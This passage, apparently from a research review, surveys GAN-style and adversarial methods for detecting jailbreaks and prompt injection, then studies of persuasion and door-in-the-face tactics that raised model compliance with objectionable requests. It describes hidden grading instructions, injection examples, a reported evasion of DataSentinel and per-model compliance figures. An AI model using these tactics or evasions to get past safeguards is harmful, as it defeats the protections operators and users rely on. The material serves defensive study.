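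Another method trains the GAN to convergence, then freezes the generator and continues to train the discriminator. *Generative Subspace Adversarial Active Learning for Outlier Detection in Multiple Views* (2024) does this with several discriminators, each trained on a different part of the data. The formula for D* suggests that freezing would not help if the generator already matched the benign data exactly, because further training would still move the discriminator's output toward 0.5.

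### Generating examples at the edge

A designer can also change the generator's goal. In *Fence GAN*, Ngo, Winarto and colleagues (2019) argue that a standard GAN makes a poor anomaly detector because it encourages generated examples to overlap with the real ones. They want the generated examples to surround the real data like a fence, so they train the generator to lower the average of

log |α − D(G(z))|,

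where α is a score that the designer chooses to mark the edge. With α = 0.5, a generated example that scores 0.9 is too far inside the normal data and one that scores 0.1 is too far outside. Either way, training moves it towards the edge. They also give generated examples less weight in the discriminator's training, so that it makes fewer mistakes on real ones.

In one test, the researchers treated each handwritten digit in turn as the anomaly and the other nine as normal. Fence GAN did better than the four other methods on all but one digit. But its performance depends on its settings, which the researchers tuned for each dataset. In a simple two-dimensional example, poor settings left the generated examples far from the real ones or mixed in with them.

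It may also be hard to generate unusual examples on every side of the normal data. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017) used a GAN to generate such examples close to the normal data. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) tried this approach and found that, even after much tuning, the examples didn't cover the whole boundary. An attack that fell in a gap could get a high score, as if it were normal.

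*Old is Gold* (2020) trains a discriminator to tell good image reconstructions from bad ones. The bad examples come from a copy of the generator saved early in training, when it still rebuilt images poorly. This is meant to prepare the discriminator for unusual inputs, which the finished generator should also rebuild badly.

### Scoring without the discriminator's verdict

The best-known GAN anomaly detectors don't use D(x) as the score. Schlegl, Seeböck and colleagues (2017) presented the first, AnoGAN, in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Generative Adversarial Networks to Guide Marker Discovery*. They trained a GAN on a million small patches from scans of healthy retinas, so the generator learned to produce only healthy-looking patches.

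To check a new patch x, AnoGAN searches for the random list z whose generated patch is most like x. It starts from a random guess and improves it in 500 steps. It then calculates

score = 0.9 × (total difference between the pixels of x and G(z)) + 0.1 × (total difference between their features),

where the features are the numbers in one of the discriminator's inner layers. A healthy patch should have a close match, while a diseased one should not.

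Schlegl and colleagues tested AnoGAN on 8,192 patches from ten healthy scans and ten that contained fluid, a sign of disease:

| Score | AUROC | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator's output for the patch | 0.72 | 51% | 10% |
| Pixel difference and discriminator's output for the match | 0.88 | 76% | 15% |
| Pixel difference and inner-layer features (AnoGAN) | 0.89 | 73% | 11% |

AnoGAN detected anomalies much better than the discriminator's output alone. But using the discriminator's inner-layer features instead of its output raised AUROC by only 0.01, and the pixel difference alone reportedly works well. Most of the detection therefore came from the generator's failure to reproduce diseased tissue.

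The search makes AnoGAN slow. *GANomaly* (Akcay, Atapour-Abarghouei and Breckon, 2018) replaces it with three steps. An encoder compresses the image into a short list of numbers, a decoder rebuilds the image from that list, and a second encoder compresses the rebuilt image. The score is the total difference between the two lists. If the decoder leaves out a hidden gun because it has only learned to draw ordinary luggage, the second list should differ from the first. The discriminator helps train the other networks but is not used to compute the score.

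GANomaly took less than 3 milliseconds per image, while AnoGAN took about 7 seconds. It was also more accurate on most of the X-ray tests:

| Anomaly | AnoGAN: AUROC | GANomaly: AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Guns in baggage | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Gun parts in baggage | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Knives in baggage | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Concealed firearms in a government test set | 0.70 | 0.88 |

GANomaly was barely better than chance at finding knives, which the researchers attribute to the knives' simple shape. It also did less well on everyday photographs when the anomaly resembled something normal, such as a cat among dogs. Jailbreaks would pose the same difficulty, because many resemble ordinary requests for fiction. GANomaly could also rebuild some anomalies, such as a handwritten 2 when its training data had none, so a rebuilt output that looks right doesn't prove that an input is normal.

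### When the generator repeats itself

A generator can fool the discriminator without learning to imitate all the data. It may produce only variations on a few convincing outputs, whatever random numbers it receives. Researchers call this mode collapse. Goodfellow and colleagues warned in 2014 that it can happen when the generator trains too much between the discriminator's updates.

For a detector, mode collapse can cause both false alarms and missed attacks. Suppose the bookshop's customers mostly ask about opening hours or for recommendations, and each kind of question has a benign density of 0.02. The generator collapses and produces only questions about opening hours, with a density of 0.08. For those questions, D* falls to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.08) = 0.2, so the detector may flag innocent customers. For recommendations, the generator's density is close to zero and D* is close to 1. The discriminator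 has had almost no training on fake requests for recommendations, so a jailbreak disguised as one could pass.

Ngo and colleagues saw the second effect in their two-dimensional example. When the generated points gathered in one small region, the discriminator treated most of the surrounding space as normal. They added a term to the generator's training that rewards it for spreading out its examples. Liu and colleagues instead extended SO-GAAL to use several generators with different objectives to cover more of the data.

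Designers can also combine several complete GANs. *GAN Ensemble for Anomaly Detection* (2020) pairs generators and discriminators at random during training, so each discriminator trains on examples from more than one generator. *Quantum enhanced ensemble GANs for anomaly detection in continuous biomanufacturing* (2025) trains its GANs separately and raises an alarm if any discriminator flags the input, because a single discriminator learns only the boundary between normal data and its own generator's output. This rule produces more false alarms. If ten discriminators each flagged 1% of benign prompts independently, the system would flag 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6% of them.

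### Why text is harder than images

A generator improves by making small changes to its output that raise the discriminator's score, and it uses the discriminator's gradient to find them. This is straightforward with images, since a pixel can become 1% brighter. But text consists of separate tokens, so a slightly changed word may not match anything in the vocabulary, as Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) explain in *SeqGAN*. For example, no word lies 1% of the way from "butler" to "gardener". The gradient therefore can't pass through the choice of words.

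SeqGAN avoids the gradient by using reinforcement learning. The generator writes a complete text, and its reward is the discriminator's estimate of how likely the text is to be real. To score a word in the middle, the system finishes the text in several ways and averages the rewards. Suppose the text so far is "The murderer was the". If three endings that begin with "butler" score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7, the word gets a reward of 0.6. If three that begin with "lamp" score 0.1, 0.2 and 0, it gets 0.1. Training then makes "butler" more likely. Scoring words this way requires generating many extra texts, and the generator first needs ordinary training in predicting the next word. *Adversarially Regularized Autoencoders* (2017) notes that reward-based methods for text often need such training.

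That paper takes the other common approach, in which an autoencoder converts each text into a list of continuous numbers and the GAN learns to generate similar lists instead of words. Unlike words, these numbers can change by small amounts, so the gradient works as it does for images. *Collaborative Training of GANs in Continuous and Discrete Spaces for Text Generation* (2020) combines the two approaches.

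Working with lists of numbers suits detection particularly well, because a language model already turns every prompt into such lists, called hidden states, and the detector needs no readable text from the generator. Kong and Ramanan's GANs usually worked better on an image classifier's features than on pixels, which also supports this approach. However, the generator could produce hidden states that no real prompt would cause. The discriminator might then learn to spot artificial hidden states without getting any better at recognising attacks.

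### Tests on text

In *GAN Augmented Text Anomaly Detection with Sequences of Deep Statistics*, Ben Fadhel and Nyarko (2019) argue against relying on a discriminator's "fake" category because generated texts don't represent all the unknown kinds of anomaly and become more like real texts as training continues. Instead, they recorded the output of each inner layer as the discriminator processed a text, and trained an autoencoder to reconstruct this sequence of outputs. They used the reconstruction error as the anomaly score.

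The normal texts were posts from internet discussion groups, and the anomalies were film reviews. The table gives the reconstruction errors for 325 texts of each kind, in millionths:

| | Posts | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 125 | 755 |
| Lowest | 11 | 11 |
| Lower quartile | 74 | 668 |
| Median | 107 | 788 |
| Upper quartile | 157 | 901 |
| Highest | 752 | 1,306 |

A threshold just above 752 would have flagged more than half the reviews and none of the posts. But at least one review had an error as low as the lowest error among the posts, so a threshold low enough to flag every review would also have flagged nearly every post.

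This shows that the inner layers can carry useful information about unfamiliar text, but film reviews differ from discussion posts in subject, style and format, and a jailbreak can be much closer to a benign prompt. Ben Fadhel and Nyarko write that the film reviews played no part in training, but also that the GAN trained on both datasets. If the second statement is right, the reviews were not new to the discriminator. They also did not compare their system with a simpler one, so the benefit of using a GAN is unclear.

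Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *NLP-ADBench*, did make such a comparison. They tested SO-GAAL and seven other anomaly detectors on embeddings of text from eight datasets. The detectors trained only on normal texts, then had to find anomalies such as spam among ordinary emails or world news among other news. These are the average AUROCs for SO-GAAL and three of the others:

| Detector | BERT embeddings | OpenAI embeddings |
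|---|---|---|
| SO-GAAL (GAN discriminator) | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Autoencoder | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| LOF (compares how crowded each text's neighbourhood is) | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| LUNAR (a neural network version of the same idea) | 0.69 | 0.86 |

SO-GAAL was no better than chance on average, and its highest score on any dataset was 0.62. The comparison may be somewhat unfair because Li and colleagues used each method's default settings, and SO-GAAL's came from a paper on other kinds of data. Their results may also contain errors, because on two datasets SO-GAAL's scores with the two sets of embeddings are identical to four decimal places. Even so, the gap is large, and the simpler detectors also ran on default settings.

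SO-GAAL's worst result was an AUROC of 0.24, with OpenAI embeddings on BBC news stories. The anomalies were entertainment stories, and the discriminator usually scored them as more normal than the politics and business stories it was trained on. GAN training doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't constrain the score where neither the real data nor the generator supplies examples.

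## How well have GAN-style detectors worked against prompt attacks?

Detectors that borrow from GANs have done much better against prompt attacks than SO-GAAL did on ordinary text, but they also get more help in training. They learn from examples labelled as malicious or benign, and a generator supplies harder ones, so they are supervised classifiers rather than anomaly detectors. Most of the studies can't separate the effect of the generator from that of the labelled data. The study with the best controls attributes about half of the improvement to the generator.

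### A discriminator for hidden states

*CAVGAN* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest thing to a GAN discriminator for jailbreaks. The discriminator reads the hidden states at one layer of the model it protects. The name refers to concept activation vectors, which are directions among the hidden states that correspond to an idea such as harmfulness. The generator takes the hidden state of a malicious prompt and returns a list of numbers to add to it, so that the discriminator classifies the result as benign. Working with numbers instead of words avoids the main difficulty of training a GAN on text.

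The discriminator trains on the hidden states of benign prompts, malicious prompts, and malicious prompts that the generator has perturbed. Let D(h) be its estimate of the probability that hidden state h comes from a benign prompt. (The paper's formulas switch between scoring benign and malicious prompts. Here a high score always means benign.) Training adjusts the discriminator to raise

V = average of log D(h) over benign prompts + average of log(1 − D(h)) over malicious prompts + average of log(1 − D(h + G(h))) over perturbed malicious prompts,

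and adjusts the generator G to raise D(h + G(h)).

The best possible discriminator follows from the same argument as for an ordinary GAN. If the three kinds of hidden state have densities p_benign, p_malicious and p_perturbed at h, then h contributes

p_benign × log D(h) + (p_malicious + p_perturbed) × log(1 − D(h)),

which is largest when

D*(h) = p_benign / (p_benign + p_malicious + p_perturbed).

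Some invented densities show how this differs from an ordinary GAN:

| Prompt | p_benign | p_malicious | p_perturbed | D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about the bookshop's opening hours, early in training | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.95 |
| The same question, once the generator matches the benign prompts | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Plainly harmful request | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.005 |
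| Jailbreak unlike anything in training | 0 | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

A perfect generator makes an ordinary discriminator useless. In CAVGAN, a perfect generator would lower the scores of benign prompts to 0.5, but plainly harmful requests would still score close to 0 because the discriminator trains on labelled examples of them. A threshold below 0.5 would therefore still separate the two. The discriminator could not catch a jailbreak whose hidden state looked just like a benign prompt's, and the labels also don't help with the last row of the table.

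### What CAVGAN's results show

Li and colleagues trained the two networks on 100 plainly harmful requests from public collections and 100 benign prompts written by GPT-4. Like MTK and Learning to Detect, the method therefore needs harmful requests for training but no jailbreak prompts. Each network has only four layers.

When the discriminator flags a prompt, the system doesn't block it. It sends the prompt back to the model with a warning that the text contains disguised harmful content and an instruction to refuse. The researchers tested this on jailbreaks from a collection called SafeEdit and on ordinary instructions from a dataset called Alpaca. They compared it with SmoothLLM and RA-LLM, which make random changes to a prompt to see whether an attack still works. The table leaves out SmoothLLM, which did worse than RA-LLM on every measure:

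| Model | Attacks stopped: no defence | Attacks stopped: RA-LLM | Attacks stopped: CAVGAN | Benign prompts answered: no defence | Benign prompts answered: RA-LLM | Benign prompts answered: CAVGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25.12% | 78.60% | 91.12% | 98.00% | 85.80% | 91.40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.34% | 73.78% | 77.22% | 99.60% | 92.80% | 93.60% |
| Mistral 8B | 18.59% | 71.18% | 76.37% | 99.60% | 89.20% | 91.06% |

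The paper's headline average of 84.17% of attacks stopped covers only Qwen and Llama. Including Mistral lowers the average to 81.57%.

These figures are not true positive rates, because the model can refuse a prompt that the discriminator missed or answer one that it flagged. But they do set a lower limit. If the model answers unflagged prompts just as it did before, the discriminator must have flagged at least 88% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on Qwen, 74% on Llama and 71% on Mistral. By the same reasoning, it must have flagged at least 6% to 9% of benign prompts, depending on the model. (The paper gives the fall in benign answers on Qwen as 10.06%, but the two rates in the table imply 6.7%.)

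In Xin and colleagues' tests, LlamaGuard wrongly flagged about 6% of harmless requests chosen to resemble harmful ones. That rate would be high for ordinary instructions, but these requests are much harder to judge.

The results also don't show whether the GAN helped. The paper starts from the observation that a simple classifier can separate malicious from benign prompts at almost every layer of a model, so that classifier was the natural comparison. Li and colleagues compared CAVGAN only with SmoothLLM and RA-LLM, which don't learn from labelled hidden states. A plain classifier trained on the same 200 prompts might have beaten both methods too. The researchers also didn't test an attacker who knew about the discriminator, or report results separately for emotional coercion.

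The generator's success rate rose to 98% with 100 training examples but fell to 91% with 150. The researchers attribute the drop partly to the instability of GAN training. They didn't test how the amount of training data affected the discriminator.

### Attack prompts written by a GAN

CAVGAN's generator never writes a prompt. *SeqGAN*'s does, and so does that of RelGAN, a later design. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Attacks with LSTM-Based Generative Adversarial Networks* (2025) trained both on about 52,000 messages in which people tried to make a chatbot reveal a password. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned a small Llama model on the same messages. They then ran new messages from each source through Meta's PromptGuard:

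| Source of the messages | Share flagged by PromptGuard |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 99.57% |
| RelGAN | 99.19% |
| People | 99.16% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 93.75% |

The GANs wrote poorly, and SeqGAN's messages had the worst grammar and were the hardest to understand. The researchers suggest that detectors should check language quality, as email filters do for phishing messages. But PromptGuard flagged human-written messages just as often, so poor language probably isn't why it flagged the GANs' messages. The researchers think the GANs mostly imitated the attacks they were trained on, which PromptGuard could already recognise.

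The researchers did not test a filter for language quality. Such a filter would probably miss the Llama messages, which were more grammatical than the human ones and the most likely to pass PromptGuard. It might also flag a bookshop customer writing in a second language. PromptGuard's high scores are weak evidence too, because the researchers did not measure its false alarms. In Xin and colleagues' tests, PromptGuard flagged every harmless request.

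A GAN that repeats familiar attacks is of little use for training a detector. The other systems in this section use language models to write attacks or search for them directly.

### Evolving a written instruction

*AEGIS* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) alternates between a "generator" and a "discriminator", as a GAN does, but trains no networks. It is set in a university course where a language model grades essays and some students hide instructions in theirs to get a higher mark. The discriminator is a prompt that asks a language model whether an essay contains such an instruction, and the generator is a set of attack prompts.

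In each round, the system first improves the attack against the current best detection prompt. It then improves the detection prompt against the current best attack:

1. Test the detection prompt and collect its mistakes.
2. Ask a language model to explain the mistakes and suggest changes.
3. Ask the model to rewrite the prompt accordingly.
4. Score the new versions and keep the best ones.

The suggestions play the part of a gradient, since they indicate which way to change the prompt. The system stores past suggestions so that the model doesn't keep repeating them. It scores each version by

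0.5 × TPR + 0.5 × true negative rate.

The researchers used 50 essays written by a GPT model to develop the prompts with GPT-4.1-mini. They then tested the prompts on 143 essays in which real students had hidden instructions and 100 clean ones. The results are averages over three runs:

| Round | TPR | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
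| 8 | 0.84 | 0.89 |

The first round produced 60 of the 76 percentage points of improvement, mainly because the starting prompt was poor. One example of a starting prompt asks whether the essay contains anything unrelated to the task, but a hidden request for a good mark can seem relevant. Later versions ask about any wording that might influence the grade, including polite suggestions and conditional statements. They also tell the model to report an attack whenever it is unsure, which works like lowering a threshold and may explain much of the rise in false alarms from 1% to 11%. The test used only 100 clean essays, so the true share of honest students wrongly flagged could be anywhere from about 6% to 19%.

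A human-written prompt had a TPR of 0.64 and a true negative rate of 0.91, so AEGIS caught 20 percentage points more attacks with slightly more false alarms. However, the 143 attacks had escaped detection in the course, and the human prompt was adapted from one used there, so it would probably do better on a fresh sample. LlamaGuard caught 61% of the attacks and a perplexity filter caught 54%, but neither is designed to find requests for a better grade.

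To test whether the alternation matters, Liu and colleagues also improved the detection prompt against a fixed set of attacks. The prompt overfitted to those attacks and had a lower TPR on the students' essays. The paper shows the drop only in a graph, without giving its size, so the result supports using an evolving opponent but doesn't give a precise estimate of the benefit. Removing the store of past suggestions lowered the TPR by about 5%, and improving the prompt for TPR alone, ignoring false alarms, also made the defence worse.

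The finished prompt depends heavily on the model that reads it:

| Model | TPR with the starting prompt | TPR with the final prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini (used in training) | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.04 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.01 | 0.15 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash did almost as well with the poor starting prompt as GPT-4.1-mini did after one round of improvement. GPT-4.1-nano, the weakest performer, missed 85% of attacks even with the final prompt. Four rounds of developing a prompt specifically for GPT-4.1-nano raised its detection rate to only 34%, compared with 90% for GPT-5-mini. A company that switched to a cheaper model could lose most of its protection even if it kept the same prompt.

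### Generating examples that a classifier gets wrong

A GAN can also supply training data for a separate detector. *EVAX* (2026) describes such a system for detecting attacks on computer hardware. Its discriminator performed poorly as a detector because it had only learned to tell real attacks from generated ones. The researchers therefore trained another detector on the generated attacks, including those that consistently fooled the discriminator.

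Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, apply a similar idea to harmful text in several languages. Their classifier, DuoGuard, has 0.5 billion parameters, and their generator is a language model with 8 billion parameters and no safety restrictions. The generator writes eight new versions of a labelled example in a chosen language. These are supposed to keep the original label, and DuoGuard tries to classify them.

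If x̃ is a generated text and y is its correct label, the generator's reward is

r = −log p(y | x̃),

where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. A text that the classifier gets right with a probability of 0.9 earns 0.11, while one to which it gives only 0.2 earns 1.61. In practice, the researchers train the generator to prefer texts that the classifier gets wrong to those it gets right. They add the misclassified texts to the training data and retrain the classifier from scratch. A penalty stops the generator from moving too far from its original behaviour, where it might earn rewards by writing nonsense.

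As in CAVGAN, the labels keep the classifier useful even against an optimal generator. Deng and colleagues prove that the game has an equilibrium and that training converges to it under certain conditions. But their proof, like the original one for GANs, assumes ideal conditions that real networks don't meet.

DuoGuard had an average F1 of 74.9% on six English test sets, compared with 63.4% for the 8-billion-parameter version of LlamaGuard 3, and it ran more than three times as fast. Most of the lead comes from RTP-LX, a test of toxic language where DuoGuard scored 91.7% and LlamaGuard 48.5%. Without that test, the averages would be 71.6% and 66.4%. LlamaGuard did better on two of the six sets. The tests mostly measure recognition of harmful content, so they provide little evidence of how well either model detects disguised attacks.

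It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from training the generator and detector against each other and how much came from better data. English made up 81% of the original examples but only 13% of those generated in the first round. Performance in French, German and Spanish improved substantially after that round, but it might have improved with any generator that wrote more text in those languages. The main experiments don't include a frozen generator producing the same mix of languages, which would have separated the two effects.

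Another result suggests that much of the value lies in the data. The researchers used the examples developed against DuoGuard to train a different small model, Llama 3.2 1B. Its average F1 in English was 75.7%, compared with 45.2% for the version of LlamaGuard built on the same model. The examples were therefore useful for more than correcting DuoGuard's own mistakes.

### A detector that is meant to be fooled

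Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, used an adversarial game to improve a prompt-injection detector based on an earlier method called known-answer detection. Suppose the bookshop wants to check a customer review before its chat model reads it. The detector prompts a separate language model to repeat a secret word, such as "marigold", and ignore the review that follows. If the review is clean, the model should answer "marigold". If the review contains an instruction to reveal the ending of a novel, the model may follow that instead and omit "marigold", which raises an alarm.

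A model that is easily distracted therefore makes a better detector. Liu and colleagues fine-tune their detector to follow injected instructions more readily while still repeating the secret word when the text is clean. Training alternates between searching for injections that pass the detector and still mislead the main model, and adjusting the detector to catch them.

The researchers tested the fine-tuned detector on seven tasks and nine existing kinds of attack. Its false positive rate was close to zero, and it missed at most 7% of attacks. The original method, which used an ordinary language model, wrongly flagged up to 10% of clean texts on one task and missed up to 21% of the attacks created by automated optimisation. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of adversarial training from that of fine-tuning, because the original method used neither. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of injections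 might have produced some of the improvement.

DataSentinel also did well against three attacks its developers adapted to it, except when the injected task was the same as the application's own task. In independent tests, however, *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) reduced DataSentinel's detection rate to below 13% in almost all cases and concluded that the fine-tuning did not improve robustness. Training against an opponent evidently did not prepare the detector for an opponent with a different strategy.

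DataSentinel also did poorly on prompt leaking, a related attack in which queries try to make an application reveal its developer's hidden instructions. It flagged only 38.3% of these queries in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026). Many of them ask for the instructions without trying to divert the model to another task. DataSentinel had not been trained to detect such requests, so the low rate reflects its limited scope more than a failure at its intended job.

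### Measuring the opponent's contribution

The best evidence on the value of the game comes from Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DARWIN*. They started with Qwen3Guard, an existing supervised classifier, and trained it against an automated attacker that disguises prompts in many ways. The attacker collects new techniques over time and learns which ones the current classifier misses. In each round, the classifier trains on both the disguised prompts and the originals to lower

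average of −log p(correct label | disguised prompt) + average of −log p(correct label | original prompt).

The second average helps it keep its accuracy on prompts without any disguise.

The researchers also trained versions with parts of the game removed, using the same number of examples and the same budget. The table gives the average TPR on nine collections of harmful prompts:

| Training | TPR |
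|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard before this training | 84.7% |
| Fixed set of disguised prompts | 89.6% |
| New prompts each round, from a fixed attacker with 100 techniques | 90.3% |
| Attacker that gains techniques but gets no feedback from the classifier | 91.7% |
| New prompts each round, from a fixed attacker with 200 techniques | 92.5% |
| Full game | 95.0% |

Training on a fixed set of disguised prompts produced 4.9 of the 10.3 percentage points of improvement. The other 5.4 points came from generating prompts against the current classifier and letting the attacker adapt to it. This second gain is worthwhile because it halves the share of missed attacks, from 10.4% to 5.0%, but a company could get most of it by using a strong attacker that never changes.

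This comparison covers only harmful prompts, so the false positive rate matters too. The attacker normally disguises benign prompts as well as malicious ones, so the classifier can't treat the disguise itself as proof of harm. Qi and colleagues measured false alarms with and without this step:

| Training | FPR on everyday practical questions | FPR on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones |
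|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.2% | 20% |
| No disguised benign prompts | 18.5% | 41% |
| No benign prompts at all | 41.8% | 75% |

Both simpler versions caught more attacks than the full method, but with a drawback that would make them unusable. This result also raises a concern about CAVGAN, whose generator perturbs only malicious prompts. Its discriminator may have learned to recognise the perturbation instead of the harm, which could account for some of its false alarms.

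The game helped more clearly against attack families that the researchers had kept out of training. These attacks still got past the full version 26% of the time, compared with 38% for the version whose attacker received no feedback. A classifier trained against a fixed attacker with only 50 techniques missed 49% of them. Training against an attacker that responds to the classifier therefore seems to help the classifier learn general features of disguised attacks.

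## Can emotional coercion be told apart from ordinary emotion?

Qi and colleagues had to train their classifier on disguised benign prompts so that it wouldn't treat the disguise as a sign of harm. This problem is harder with emotional coercion, because sincere people write emotional messages every day. A grieving person and an attacker can send the same words. A detector therefore has to consider more than the emotion, such as the accompanying request, the rest of the conversation or the model's answer.

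### Six forms of pressure

Giarrusso and colleagues divide persuasion into six categories, based largely on an earlier list of forty techniques. The categories are appeals to logic and evidence; appeals to authority and social norms; emotional appeals, praise and reminders of past favours; repetition of the same instruction; claims of urgency or scarcity; and open coercion, such as warnings of bad consequences. Because emotional appeals, praise and favours share one category, counting attacks by category can't show whether guilt works better than flattery.

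Ackles and Whitson make finer distinctions. Their categories come from Evan Stark's book *Coercive Control*, which describes how men dominate women in relationships. Twelve of the categories need no physical contact, so they could also describe a conversation with a model. The table matches six forms of emotional pressure to the nearest of the twelve:

| Form | What a bookshop customer might do | Nearest category |
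|---|---|---|
| Distress | Mention a dying aunt who longs to know the ending | Protective leverage (exploiting concern for others) |
| Guilt | Call the model heartless for refusing | Degradation (lowering the target's standing) |
| Threat | Threaten to have the chatbot replaced | Threat (making compliance a matter of self-interest) |
| Flattery | Praise the model's taste in novels | Instrumental affection (disguising control as care) |
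| Debt | Point out that they have just left a five-star review | Instrumental affection |
| Claimed affection | Claim to be the model's oldest friend | Instrumental affection |

The categories fit loosely, especially for flattery, which has no category of its own. Several of the other categories involve little emotion. "Regulation" means controlling the target through rules and routines. "Identity imposition" means giving the target an identity the controller designed, which in a jailbreak is a kind of role play.

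### Judging the relationship or the answer

Most jailbreak research examines whether the model produced something forbidden. Ackles and Whitson argue that researchers should also study the interaction that led to it. A user and a chat model respond to each other throughout a conversation, so they have a kind of relationship. A user who sets the terms of that relationship can use the tactics of an abusive partner to exploit the model's tendency to seek approval. The argument does not depend on whether the model feels anything.

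If Ackles and Whitson are right, a single message is often not enough to judge by. Stark describes coercive control as a pattern rather than a series of separate acts. A bookshop customer who mentions a dying aunt once may simply be sad, but one who then praises the model and later threatens it, changing tactics after every refusal, looks much more like an attacker.

Judging the answer instead avoids the question of sincerity. The bookshop wants to keep the ending secret whether or not the aunt exists. A check on the answer would block the ending for every customer but still allow a sympathetic reply to someone who is really grieving. The same reasoning applies to more serious requests, since instructions for making a weapon are no safer when the person asking is upset.

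But checks on answers come late and can miss disguised harmful answers. Some answers are also safe for one person and dangerous for another. For example, a question about the maximum dose of a medicine calls for a different reply if the user has just written about wanting to die. The user's emotional state is then a reason for care, not evidence of an attack.

Ackles and Whitson studied only one jailbreak, which builds a romance between the model and the user, so their work can't settle the question. They note that the same writer's jailbreaks for a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, rely mainly on forged policies instead. This might mean that newer models resist romantic pressure better, but Ackles and Whitson did not test that.

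### How much persuasion changes compliance

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, measured the effect of social pressure directly. They asked three models that reason before answering (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash) how to make six regulated substances. They tested seven principles of persuasion described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who took part in the study. For each principle, they compared prompts that used it with matching prompts that did not. They ran 500 conversations for every combination, which makes 3 × 6 × 7 × 2 × 500 = 126,000. Overall, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%:

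| Principle | What it relies on | Compliance without it | Compliance with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Respect for experts | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | Consistency with an earlier, easier request | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | A favour that calls for a return | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | Limited time | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof | What other people do | 57% | 76% |
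| Unity | A shared identity, such as family | 23% | 45% |

Liking, reciprocity and unity are the closest to emotional coercion, because they correspond to flattery, debt and a claimed relationship. These three raised compliance by an average of 12 percentage points, from 22% to 34%, while the other four raised it by 18.5 points. Emotional pressure worked, but most of its effect came from unity, and the strongest principle, commitment, involves little emotion. Meincke and colleagues warn against treating the results as a ranking, because the effects depended heavily on each prompt's wording. They did not test distress, guilt or threats.

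The effect would probably be smaller for requests that models refuse firmly. The researchers chose substances that the models only sometimes refused to explain, because persuasion can change the response most in those cases. An earlier study by the same team found a larger increase on GPT-4o mini, from 33.4% to 72.1%. Newer models may be more resistant, but the earlier study also used an easier request.

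In this experiment, the two prompts in each pair were similar in length, tone and context, yet the unity prompts almost doubled compliance. This is discouraging for detection, because a detector would have to respond to a small difference in meaning. The models' reasoning might help, since they sometimes identified the tactic there. One wrote that the user was trying to "butter me up". A detector could search for such remarks if the company running the detector has access to the reasoning.

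### Asking for less after a refusal

Guilt and debt may also explain the door-in-the-face technique, in which someone makes a large request, is refused, and then asks for something smaller. People are more likely to grant the smaller request than if they had heard it first. Psychologists disagree about why. Their explanations include guilt, a felt duty to return the concession, and the contrast between the two requests.

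Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested the technique on nine models with 60 pairs of requests. Each smaller request asked for an opinion about which member of a group of real institutions deserved a particular criticism. The larger version told the model to rank every member, call the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagreed. Jordan put each smaller request to each model ten times directly and ten times after the larger one. An answer counted as compliance only if two other models both judged it so:

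| Model | Compliance when asked directly | Compliance after the larger request | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 65.8% | +36.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 32.3% | +25.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 37.0% | +16.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 17.3% | +13.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 51.2% | +5.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 12.0% | −2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 43.3% | −15.5 |
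| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 13.8% | −16.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 1.7% | −23.0 |

The changes for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash could be due to chance, but the others are too large for that. To find out why the models differed, Jordan also tested the smaller request after a refusal on an unrelated subject. This raised compliance on Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 but clearly lowered it on five other models. On all nine models, compliance was higher when the refused request was a larger version of the same one than when it was unrelated. The concession therefore seems to increase compliance on every model, but on some models the earlier refusal reduces it by more.

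Despite these results, the technique was not a useful jailbreak when Jordan tried it on six of the models, using requests from public test sets that each model sometimes refused. It did not significantly raise compliance on any of them, and on Opus 5 compliance fell by 13.3 points. What the request asked for mattered far more than the tactic. Most of the requests asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. When Jordan replaced 265 of them with requests to explain the same topic, the models answered 263 on all four tries.

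The study also shows a limit of detectors that read one message at a time. The smaller request was worded identically whether or not a larger one came first, so such a detector would give it the same score both times. Yet Opus 5 was more than twice as likely to comply after the larger request. The models' replies would not help either, because none of the 5,400 in the door-in-the-face condition mentioned a persuasion tactic.

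### Why a plea looks normal

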